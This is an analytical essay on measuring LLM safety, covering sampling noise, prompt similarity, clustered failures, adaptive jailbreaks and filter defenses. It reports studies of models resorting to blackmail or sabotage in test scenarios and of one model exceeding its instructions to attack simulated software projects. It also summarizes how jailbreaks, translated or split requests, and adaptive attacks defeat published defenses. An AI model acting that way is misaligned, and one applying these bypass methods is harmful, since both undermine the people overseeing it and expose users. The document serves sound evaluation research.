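Random sampling can also look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model gives a safe answer to a request 90% of the time, whatever the phrasing. If an evaluator collects one answer to each of five phrasings, the chance that all five are safe is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Nearly all of the other 41% of such sets will contain both safe and unsafe answers, even though wording has no effect.

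This matters for the mixed results in *OpenSafeIntent*, because most of the models sampled their answers. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time on 62% of the requests, always on 17% and never on 21%. Even if wording had no effect, 54% of the requests would get five safe answers, 21% would get five unsafe ones and 25% would get a mix. These figures are close to the averages Uppaal and colleagues reported.

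With one answer per phrasing, we can't tell from the number of mixed sets what caused them. A model might always answer a given phrasing the same way, safely for 90% of phrasings and unsafely for the other 10%. Five randomly chosen phrasings would then give mixed results 41% of the time, just as they do for the model that is 90% safe on every phrasing. But wording completely determines whether the first model answers safely and has no effect on the second.

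Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect of sampling alone. He ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, changing the random seed and temperature but not the wording. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token.) An automated judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

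Even with only five answers per prompt, all at the highest temperature tested, 13% to 24% of prompts received more than one label. That is not far below the 25% of mixed results in *OpenSafeIntent*, although Larsen used more openly harmful prompts and three labels instead of two. Requests for copyrighted material were again the least stable, so some of the apparent inconsistency in the models' answers may come from inconsistent labeling by the judge.

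Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, between 5% and 12% of prompts received more than one label across five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding in the hardware and partly to the judge. For one model, at least nine of the 81 prompts that changed label did so because of the judge alone.

*OpenSafeIntent* nevertheless provides some evidence of a real wording effect. Uppaal and colleagues ran five of their 20 models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness in sampling. The gap in helpfulness between the best and worst phrasing averaged 0.28 for these five models and 0.29 for the other 15. If sampling had caused most of the variation, the gap should have been much smaller at temperature zero. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different models and inconsistent grading could have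 widened the gap in both.

The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested are better evidence. Some changed the elicitation probability by far more than sampling error could explain, though this result still depends on one automated judge.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of wording, sampling and scoring, an evaluator has to vary each one while holding the others fixed. She could start with the 115 ambiguous requests, each in five phrasings that people have confirmed mean the same thing, since some rewordings change the meaning. She would collect and save 20 answers to each phrasing, at the temperature real users get. Several judge models would then grade every saved answer under several versions of their instructions, and people would grade a random sample.

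| Comparison | What stays fixed | What the differences measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of one saved answer by different judges and instructions | Request, phrasing and answer | Scoring |
| Different answers to one phrasing | Request, phrasing, judge and instructions | Sampling, plus any inconsistency of the judge |
| Share of unsafe answers under each phrasing | Request, judge and instructions | Wording, after a correction for sampling |

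The correction is needed because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a phrasing has a probability p of drawing an unsafe answer and the evaluator collects n answers, chance alone gives the observed share a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For one request,

variance between phrasings = variance due to wording + average of p(1 − p)/n.

With p at 10% and n at 20, chance contributes a variance of 0.0045, or a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the observed shares had a standard deviation of 12 points, their variance would be 0.0144. Subtracting 0.0045 leaves 0.0099, so wording would account for a standard deviation of about 10 points.

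Sampling 20 answers to each phrasing would easily distinguish the two imaginary models that both gave mixed results 41% of the time. The model that ignores wording would give about 18 safe answers to every phrasing. The model that depends entirely on wording would give 20 safe answers to most phrasings and none to the rest.

The full design requires 11,500 answers per model, each graded several times. An accurate average alone requires much less. In Messing's safety example, grading once with each combination of three judges and three versions of their instructions cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one judge and one version. Using five versions and eight repeated grades per combination reduced it by only another 5% and cost more than ten times as much. But an average hides the changes on individual requests that this experiment is meant to find, so the evaluator still needs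 the repeated answers.

A smaller experiment could still show whether wording affects the results. For each request, the evaluator collects one answer to each of the five phrasings, plus five answers to one of those phrasings chosen at random, and has the same judge grade all ten. If wording has no effect, the two groups of five should have mixed results equally often. If the different phrasings have mixed results 25% of the time and the repeated phrasing only 10%, the extra 15 percentage points come from wording. A developer who found such a gap would need to test more phrasings of each request. If there were no gap, the same budget would be better spent on collecting more answers to each existing prompt.

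## Which changes to a prompt count as small, and how failures are distributed

An experiment that separates the effect of wording from the effect of sampling has to compare phrasings that people agree mean the same thing. Similarity in meaning is only one measure of how close two prompts are, and a model can behave consistently under one measure and erratically under another.

### Four measures of closeness

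Take the harmless question "How do I keep cats out of my garden?" Edit distance is the number of word edits that turn it into another prompt. Embedding distance compares the vectors that an encoder, a separate neural network, assigns to the two texts. A common formula is

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(x′)),

where E(x) is the vector for x, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The other two measures require judgment. Two prompts have the same meaning if one is a faithful paraphrase or translation of the other. They make the same underlying request if the same answer would serve the person asking, even when the sentences mean different things.

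| Changed prompt | Word edits | Likely embedding distance | Same meaning | Same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I keep cats in my garden?" | 2 | Small | No | No |
| "What stops felines from entering my yard?" | Nearly all | Small | Yes | Yes |
| "Something with paws digs up my seedlings every night. What can I do?" | Nearly all | Larger | No | Probably |

Encoders may place the first prompt close to the original because the two share a topic and most of their words, even though the first prompt asks for the opposite.

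A developer who has seen a model refuse 1,000 harmful requests usually treats two prompts as similar if they make the same request, because she wants to conclude that the model will refuse anyone who wants the same thing, however they ask for it. This measure has no degrees of similarity, since two prompts either make the same request or don't. If prompts that make the same request count as zero distance apart, the Lipschitz condition requires their elicitation probabilities to be exactly equal, whatever K is, which is a much stronger requirement than smoothness.

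Researchers therefore use substitutes that a program can calculate. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, wrote five variants of each of 2,000 harmless prompts and treated a variant as keeping the intent if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. That threshold would probably also admit the question about keeping cats in. They then scored how differently a model processed each refused prompt and the most similar prompts it had answered. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 500 of roughly 10,700 prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals and only 0.4% of Qwen's had scores that counted as severe contradictions. The score is hard to interpret because it rises when the words in the two prompts are less similar, so a high score may partly mean that the prompts were not close. Embedding similarity between whole prompts predicted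 the score only weakly.

### The same request in another form

A developer can avoid choosing a scale by naming a transformation that plainly preserves meaning. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, on the grounds that no universal standard of semantic distance exists. Their transformations include translating a request and splitting it over several messages. A model passes if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other.

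They tested models from 2023 and 2024 with disguised harmful instructions, keeping the content the same and changing how it arrived.

| Form of the input | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One message | 21.0% |
| Several messages | 24.1% |
| One image | 16.4% |
| Several images | 28.4% |

The first two averages are similar, but the attacks that succeeded often differed. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. If the form had no effect, random sampling would still produce some mismatches, but about equally many of each kind. The five-to-one imbalance suggests that the form has a real effect, at least for this model.

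Switching from English to Welsh or Tamil raised the rate of harmful answers for one model and lowered it for another. With plain text, Claude 3 Haiku gave harmful answers to 1% of requests in English, 6% in Welsh and 18% in Tamil. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 3% in English and none in Welsh or Tamil. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model recognized the harm, because the grader scored both refusals and failures to understand as zero. The models properly understood only 45% of Welsh and Tamil instructions given as text, and 3% of those shown in images.

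An evaluator should therefore test every form of input the product accepts, and send harmless instructions in each form to check that the model can follow them. If it can't, its apparent safety may not carry over to a more capable replacement.

Broomfield and colleagues also built a defense that moves unfamiliar inputs closer to familiar ones. A model rewrites each input as a plain English instruction, and the system refuses if the model refuses the rewritten version. On the two kinds of image attack that worked best against GPT-4o, the defense cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. If the rewriting were perfect, a developer would need to test only plain English, so the safety claim would depend largely on how accurate the rewriting is.

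### Ordinary questions related to refused ones

Users also ask questions related to a refused one that don't mean quite the same thing. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started with 100 harmful questions and used a model to generate about 1,000 natural-sounding related questions for each. They did not instruct the model to write jailbreaks or search for wordings that worked.

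| Model | Original questions that got a harmful answer | Originals with at least 1 failing related question | With at least 10 | With at least 100 | Average failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 123 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% | 79% | 40% | 95 |

A developer could truthfully report that GPT-4o fails on 0% of the original questions, on 3.6% of related questions picked at random, or on 89% of the original questions if a user tries 1,000 related questions for each. The 89% figure is the most sensitive to errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, those errors alone would give 86% of the original questions at least one apparent failure. They would almost never give a question ten apparent failures, so the 68% figure is better evidence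 that, for most of the questions GPT-4o refused, it really did fail on related ones.

GPT-4o failed less often on simple paraphrases than on related questions, averaging 22 failures per 1,000 paraphrases. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B failed two to four times as often on paraphrases as on related questions. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the newer models had probably trained on the original questions, which come from a public benchmark, while the older ones had not. If so, a perfect score on the originals partly reflects that training. Evaluators should write new questions and report both the average failure rate on related prompts and the share of questions with at least one failure among those prompts.

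The study offers some evidence that embedding distance matters. The researchers counted only related questions whose similarity to the original was above a threshold, and the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 fell as they raised that threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the rate was close to 80%. However, a higher threshold also leaves fewer questions, and so fewer chances to find a failure. The failure rate per question at each level of similarity would be more informative.

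### Whether failing prompts have failing neighbors

If failures were isolated points, a prompt next to a failing one would be no more likely to fail than any other. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) collected about 65 harmful requests that each of two models refused and tried 25 variations of each, such as adding a role or a hypothetical setting. GPT-4o still refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%.

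GPT-4o's failures were clustered in a minority of requests. 27.7% of requests had at least one failing variation, compared with the roughly 67% expected if failures had been spread evenly. Those requests failed on about four of their 25 variations on average. GPT-4.1's failures were also clustered, affecting 31.8% of requests instead of the expected 74%. What a prompt asked for predicted failure better than its phrasing did. GPT-4.1 at least partly complied with 24% of variations that asked for ransom notes but with none that asked for malware code. Some variations asked only for a general description, which may sometimes have been appropriate to provide, so it is less certain how clustered the harmful answers were.

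These results suggest testing more kinds of request before adding more rewordings of each. Once a model fails on a prompt, variations of that prompt become worth testing.

Some kinds of failure also seem to extend across more nearby prompts than others. Addepalli and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defense that takes a vote over responses to randomly altered copies of a prompt, on GPT-3.5. The success rate of optimized nonsense strings fell from 47% to zero, while that of the natural related questions fell only from 95% to 82%. Replacing words with synonyms gave a similar contrast. Part of the difference may arise because each original prompt had up to 1,000 natural questions, and only one had to get past the defense for the attack to succeed. Still, the contrast fits the other evidence that SmoothLLM does little against fluent prompts.

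In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far failures extend inside a model. They optimized the numbers that represent a prompt in Qwen2.5-14B, looking for two sets of points with high attack scores, one where the score was locally flat and one where it was steep. They then moved each point by a fixed amount in four directions and recorded how often the judge's verdict on the answer flipped between safe and unsafe.

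| Size of the move | Verdicts that flipped, flat points | Verdicts that flipped, steep points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 0.40 | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| 3.20 | 8.9% | 34.0% |
| 6.40 | 12.5% | 39.3% |

Making the move 128 times larger hardly affected the flat points, so they seem to lie well inside regions where the model behaves consistently. Some of those regions are probably safe, since a steady refusal also counts as "no flip" and only half of the flat points drew a harmful answer in a related check. The percentages appear to be counts out of about 56, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Most of the points tested also match no text that anyone could type. When Wu and colleagues converted such points to the nearest words, the average attack success rate fell from 37.1% to 30.3%.

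A single verdict can mislead an evaluator near the steep points, because a prompt there can pass a test and then fail after a small change. Such a prompt needs to be tested with more variations than one whose neighbors all get the same verdict.

### What a map of failures measures

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold of Failure* that failures form extended regions, which they mapped on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other how much authority it claims. GPT-5-Mini scored each prompt on both. A search program made 15,000 attempts per model, altering earlier prompts and keeping the one in each cell that drew the most harmful answer. Two judge models scored harm from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as unsafe if its score exceeded 0.5.

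| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells | Unsafe share of all cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 59% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 23% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The 93.9% is the share of cells whose worst prompt makes the model fail, not the share of all prompts that do. Because each cell keeps only its worst prompt, a cell where every prompt causes a failure looks the same as a cell where one in 40 does. On Llama-3-8B, the search made about 38 attempts for each cell it filled. If the attempts were spread evenly across cells and each had a 5% chance of causing a failure, 86% of the cells would still look unsafe.

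The unsafe share also depends on which cells the search filled. With a defense that rewrites prompts before Llama-3-8B receives them, the share fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%, but the number of unsafe cells fell from 370 to about 107 because the search filled far fewer cells. On GPT-OSS-20B, a different search method with the same budget filled 395 cells and found 18.5% of them unsafe, compared with 64.3% for the original method.

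GPT-5-Mini's result depends on the threshold. Its cells averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly 0.50, so a threshold of 0.45 would have classified much of its map as unsafe. The scoring formula may explain that ceiling. Munshi and colleagues list equal weights for the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities. If the score is the weighted sum of the two, an answer that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.5. The threshold would then be sensible, and scores just below it would be weak evidence of how close the model came to a harmful answer.

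The map may not show regions at all, because its axes record a prompt's style but not its subject. Two neighboring cells may hold a request about fraud and a request about privacy. GPT-OSS-20B's fragmented pattern could reflect such differences in subject, or chance, since the models sampled their answers. The Llama-3-8B map does show that the model's failures are not confined to one style of asking. To show that these failures form a region in the sense an evaluator needs, one would put the same request into every cell in several random wordings and record how often the model fails in each cell. The grid would then be a good checklist for choosing test inputs.

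### Distance from the training data

A model's behavior on prompts near a test prompt also depends on whether its training included similar prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this by training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measuring how often each misbehaved in fictional scenarios. In these scenarios, the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

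| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader automated audit. The model that did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior was trained on conversations much less like the test, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Similarity between training and test cases was therefore a poor predictor of how well the training generalized.

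The reasons given in the answers may be what carried over, as Kutasov and colleagues think. The quality of the answers certainly mattered. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

The pattern also appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Prompts with nearly identical wording could also produce different behavior. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when only the AI's name was changed from Claude to another name.

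A developer should therefore keep whole families of test scenarios out of training, including anything modeled on them, and vary incidental details such as names. If a model has been trained on scenarios similar to a test, a good score is evidence about its behavior in such scenarios and little beyond them.

### How to check that a distance predicts behavior

An evaluator can test a measure of distance directly by comparing pairs of prompts. She estimates each prompt's elicitation probability p from repeated answers, groups the pairs by how far apart they are, and calculates for each distance h

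γ(h) = average of ½ (p(x) − p(x′))².

Geologists use the same quantity, called a variogram, to judge how much they can infer from a drilled sample about the ground around it. For unrelated prompts, γ equals the ordinary variance of p. If the distance measure is useful, γ is much smaller for close pairs. Suppose the variance across all prompts is 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If γ is 0.01 for close pairs, closeness accounts for three quarters of the variance. If it is 0.038, knowing how the model treats one prompt barely helps predict how it treats a close neighbor.

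Comparing two batches of answers to the same prompt gives a baseline for how much verdicts vary at distance zero, when the prompt is unchanged. Larsen found that identical prompts often draw different verdicts, so this baseline can be high when each batch is small. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) also found that answers that looked safe had risky alternative continuations.

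Existing results suggest that embeddings carry some information about which prompts will fail, though not much. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) took prompts with no failures in five answers and used their embeddings and text to predict which would fail under further sampling. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of these hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with 10% by chance. The ranking is good enough to decide which prompts to sample next, but most of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

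*ProEval* (2026) relies more heavily on a distance between prompts. It maps the whole set of inputs on which a model fails by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that typically predicts an untested prompt's score from the scores of nearby tested ones. Comparing these predictions with results on withheld prompts would be another test of the distance.

Another kind of distance is how close the model is to changing its decision. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven models to see when a user's objection makes a model reverse its answer. The effect was several times larger near a model's decision boundary. But in the most affected cases, items on which the model was certain accounted for about half of the total effect, so testing only borderline prompts would miss much of the problem.

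The evaluator should calculate γ separately for each kind of request. An embedding that only distinguished ransom notes from malware code would appear to predict GPT-4.1's refusals in Heverin's data, because the two have such different failure rates. But it would not help predict which wording of a ransom-note request gets through. She should also report how many close pairs differ sharply, since the average can be small even when the model responds in opposite ways to the two prompts in a few pairs.

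## What deliberate attacks show about ordinary use

Even when responses to nearly identical prompts differ little on average, a few pairs can draw opposite responses, and attackers look for those pairs. A published jailbreak proves that a failure exists, but not that ordinary users will run into it, so people are hasty when they take it as proof that the model is unsafe for everyone. It is also hasty to dismiss a jailbreak on the grounds that normal users never write such prompts. A long clean record in ordinary use is good evidence about people who keep using the model in the same way, but it doesn't cover people or programs that search for failures.

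### How rare a failure is and how hard it is to find

Suppose a model fails only on prompts with one particular combination of nine features, such as language, tone and layout. If each feature has ten equally common options, one prompt in a billion has that combination.

| Who sends the prompts | Number of prompts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator who samples at random | 1,000 | One in a million |
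| Users of a service with a billion prompts a day, in one day | 1 billion | 63% |
| The same users in one week | 7 billion | 99.9% |
| An attacker who can tell when each feature is right | At most 90 | 100% |

The attacker needs so few prompts because she can tell from the model's responses when each feature is right, so she can find the features one at a time. She would need up to 3,000 attempts if she could detect progress only when three features were right together, and about 500 million on average if she could detect none until all nine were right.

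The failure is equally rare in ordinary use in all three cases. How often it occurs depends on what users write, while how hard it is to find depends on how much the system's responses reveal, so neither measure can be used to estimate the other. Forecasts from small tests assume that nobody adapts, so they apply only to the first three rows.

### Published defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference it makes when attackers adapt to a defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions that someone hides in an email, web page or file so that a model working for another person will follow them. Earlier tests had mostly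 used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic search methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead tailored their attacks to each defense and put few limits on computing power.

| Type of defense | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
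| Separate filters that screen text | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time in a standard test against two of the defenses in the first row. One defense in the second row had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, so the human result is the contestants' combined success rate rather than a typical attacker's.

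The attackers had favorable conditions. The search program used against the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which many real services would not reveal. The attack on one of the defenses that rely on a secret succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of the defense's design and 76% without it. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker with ample resources, as is usual in computer security, and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. Their results refute the claim that these defenses stop determined attackers, but don't show how often the defended models fail for people who aren't attacking them.

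### Why a fixed list of attacks repeats the smoothness assumption

Suppose a developer tries 200 known attacks, all of them fail, and she concludes that similar attacks will fail too. This is the same inference as the one from 1,000 refusals, applied to attacks instead of requests. It assumes that similar attacks will have similar results, but similarity is even harder to define for attacks than for prompts. SmoothLLM, for example, did much better against nonsense strings than against attacks written in fluent prose.

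A random sample from a list of known attacks won't represent future attacks, because developers tend to patch the best-known attacks first and attackers will avoid whatever has stopped working. Training a model on the listed attacks makes the test even less informative. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack. An adaptive test, in which the tester isn't limited to a list, reduces this problem, but a better attacker might still succeed where the tester failed.

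### How hard attacks have become

Some systems have nevertheless become much harder to break. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. A system released six months later required a new jailbreak, which took the expert more than seven hours to develop. The time increased roughly 40-fold, but the comparison rests on one search per system and covers only requests about biological misuse. AISI's Xander Davies, who presented the same comparison in a talk, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric."

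The time it takes to jailbreak a model also depends on the request and the model's developer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, put prices on the differences in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 known building blocks and tried them on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

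| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random in the same way as FAR.AI did.

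Because the 1,000 combinations were a random sample, the usual bound for zero failures implies with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks for the two strongest models. But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so it could still include about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound also doesn't cover attacks built from other parts, or attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues left for later versions.

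The automated judge probably made all four models look safer than they were. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful. If those error rates applied uniformly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record a 75% success rate.

For Grok and Gemini, random and expert attacks succeeded most in nearly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs. A low-effort random search could therefore help a developer predict where expert attackers will do best. But the random and expert attacks used the same building blocks, and the correlation covers only the two weaker models. Nobody knows whether it would hold for a new kind of attack.

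In October 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons published results for eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). Each model received 264 harmful requests, first as plain text and then disguised by eleven known attacks. Four of the eleven request categories show how much the attacks' effect varied.

| Category of request | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, with attacks |
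|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| All eleven categories | 11.1% | 18.7% |

The attacks had the largest effect in the categories where the models had seemed safest. Across the eleven categories, the rate for plain requests accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the rate under attack. Which rate matters more depends on who is asking. A person in distress may ask about self-harm in plain words, so the plain rate of 14.1% is more worrying for that category. Someone planning to build a weapon has a reason to try the attacks, so the rate under attack matters more for weapons requests.

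The overall rate of 18.7% is an average over eleven attacks, but an attacker can try several on the same request. If the attacks succeeded independently at that rate, someone who tried them all would get an unsafe answer to 90% of requests. If they all succeeded on the same requests, trying more than one would not help.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognized the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge misread. Whatever the reason, the failure rate under known attacks is not an upper limit on the rate for plain requests.

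The absolute rates are also doubtful. On a set of human-labeled answers, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. It must have made this error less often in the benchmark, because a 37.9% error rate would have produced more unsafe verdicts than the 18.7% it recorded. We don't know how much less often, so the comparison between columns is more useful than either column alone.

### Whether the model or the filters improved

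AISI attributes the gains to extra layers of protection, including safety training, filters that monitor conversations, and quick fixes for known jailbreaks. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variance in their robustness.

Attack times also differed between domains. One model took five hours to break for biological requests and ten minutes for others, which suggests that someone had protected that subject specifically rather than made the model more consistent in general. Davies mentions separate classifiers and additional training as possible means, but attack times alone can't distinguish the two.

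Anthropic's filters are one such layer. In the January 2026 version, a small classifier checks the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's answers. Reading the answers helps because people can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form, so there is less to recognize. An attacker can still get the model to answer in a code or language that the filter can't interpret, a risk AISI also raises.

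AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) described tests in which OpenAI's model was asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, but nobody had tried to jailbreak the model. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its instructions and attacked simulated software projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It did so in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). This behavior differs from answering harmful requests, but it shows that resistance to jailbreaks would be a poor guide to everything a model might do.

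Some of the improvement may come from the models themselves. In the MLCommons benchmark, the unsafe rate of the three smaller models rose by about 21 percentage points on average under attack, while the rate for four of the five larger models changed little or fell. Resistance in the model itself would be more durable than separate filters, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. But the sample is small, and the attacks were all already known, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

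On balance, the output of the whole system has become more regular on a few guarded subjects, but there is much less evidence that the underlying models have. A developer who tests a model with its filters on should therefore limit her claim to the filtered system. The claim wouldn't cover unfiltered use by the company's own staff or a version released with open weights.

### What a budget-limited claim supports

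Unsuccessful attacks support only a claim about particular attackers, their access and their effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attack that got seven detailed answers would not contradict this claim.

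Such a result can also support a rough estimate of future attack times. If successes come at a constant average rate of one every T hours, the chance of seeing none in 1,700 hours is

e^(−1700/T),

which is 5% when T is about 570. With 95% confidence, similar testers would then need more than 570 hours on average. The assumption of a constant rate is generous, because testers learn from their failures and share what they learn. A hundred hobbyists who each spend ten hours a week would also reach 1,700 hours in less than two weeks.

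Attacks that take the same number of hours or attempts can require very different amounts of computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computing an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. This is similar to the "work factor" in computer security, the effort needed to break a system. The study compared three kinds of attack on small open-weight models, with at most ten steps per request.

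The results show why a claim about how hard a model is to break has to name the attack. When the attack used the model's weights, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 20 times as much computing to break as a half-billion-parameter version. With an attack based on ready-made templates, which needs much less computing, it took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker would choose the templates, so the smaller increase is the one that matters. Extra safety training on another Qwen model raised the computing needed for two attacks by 16% and 43%, but the success rate of a third attack, which uses the weights, rose from 36% to 67%.

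A budget-limited claim can support practical decisions. Most attackers will give up or go elsewhere if an attack costs more than it is worth to them. If the developer fixes each jailbreak quickly, attackers must pay repeatedly. But raising the cost of attacking one model does little to prevent misuse while an equally capable model can be broken for $58.

Such a claim becomes less useful as attacks get cheaper. If better tools make attackers ten times as efficient, a $14,000 search costs $1,400, even though the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced what it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker could see only whether the system blocked each input. Anyone who had relied on the high cost of expert labor to protect these filters had to reconsider.

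Attackers can also do the resource-intensive work of finding a jailbreak on a model other than the one they are targeting. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading systems.

AI models are becoming better at searching for weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which both models broke into a simulated company network, although its design had passed a security review and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The target was a computer network, not a model's safeguards, but the clean review became outdated in the same way, because a better searcher tested the network.

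A developer should therefore date each budget-limited claim and list the events that would make it out of date, such as a new version of the system, a published attack or a large drop in the cost of search. When one of these events occurs, she can repeat the test with the best attackers available instead of waiting for someone else to show that the claim no longer holds.

### Evidence that would link attack cost to ordinary failures

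The existing evidence doesn't establish that models that cost more to attack also fail less often in ordinary use. Such a link would be useful, since attacks are much quicker to run than studies of billions of conversations. In the FAR.AI tests, all the models refused nearly every plain request about chemicals and explosives, yet the overall cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. The MLCommons data show a weak relation between results on plain and attacked requests, but the plain requests in that data are also a poor sample of ordinary use, because the researchers selected them to test for harmful behavior.

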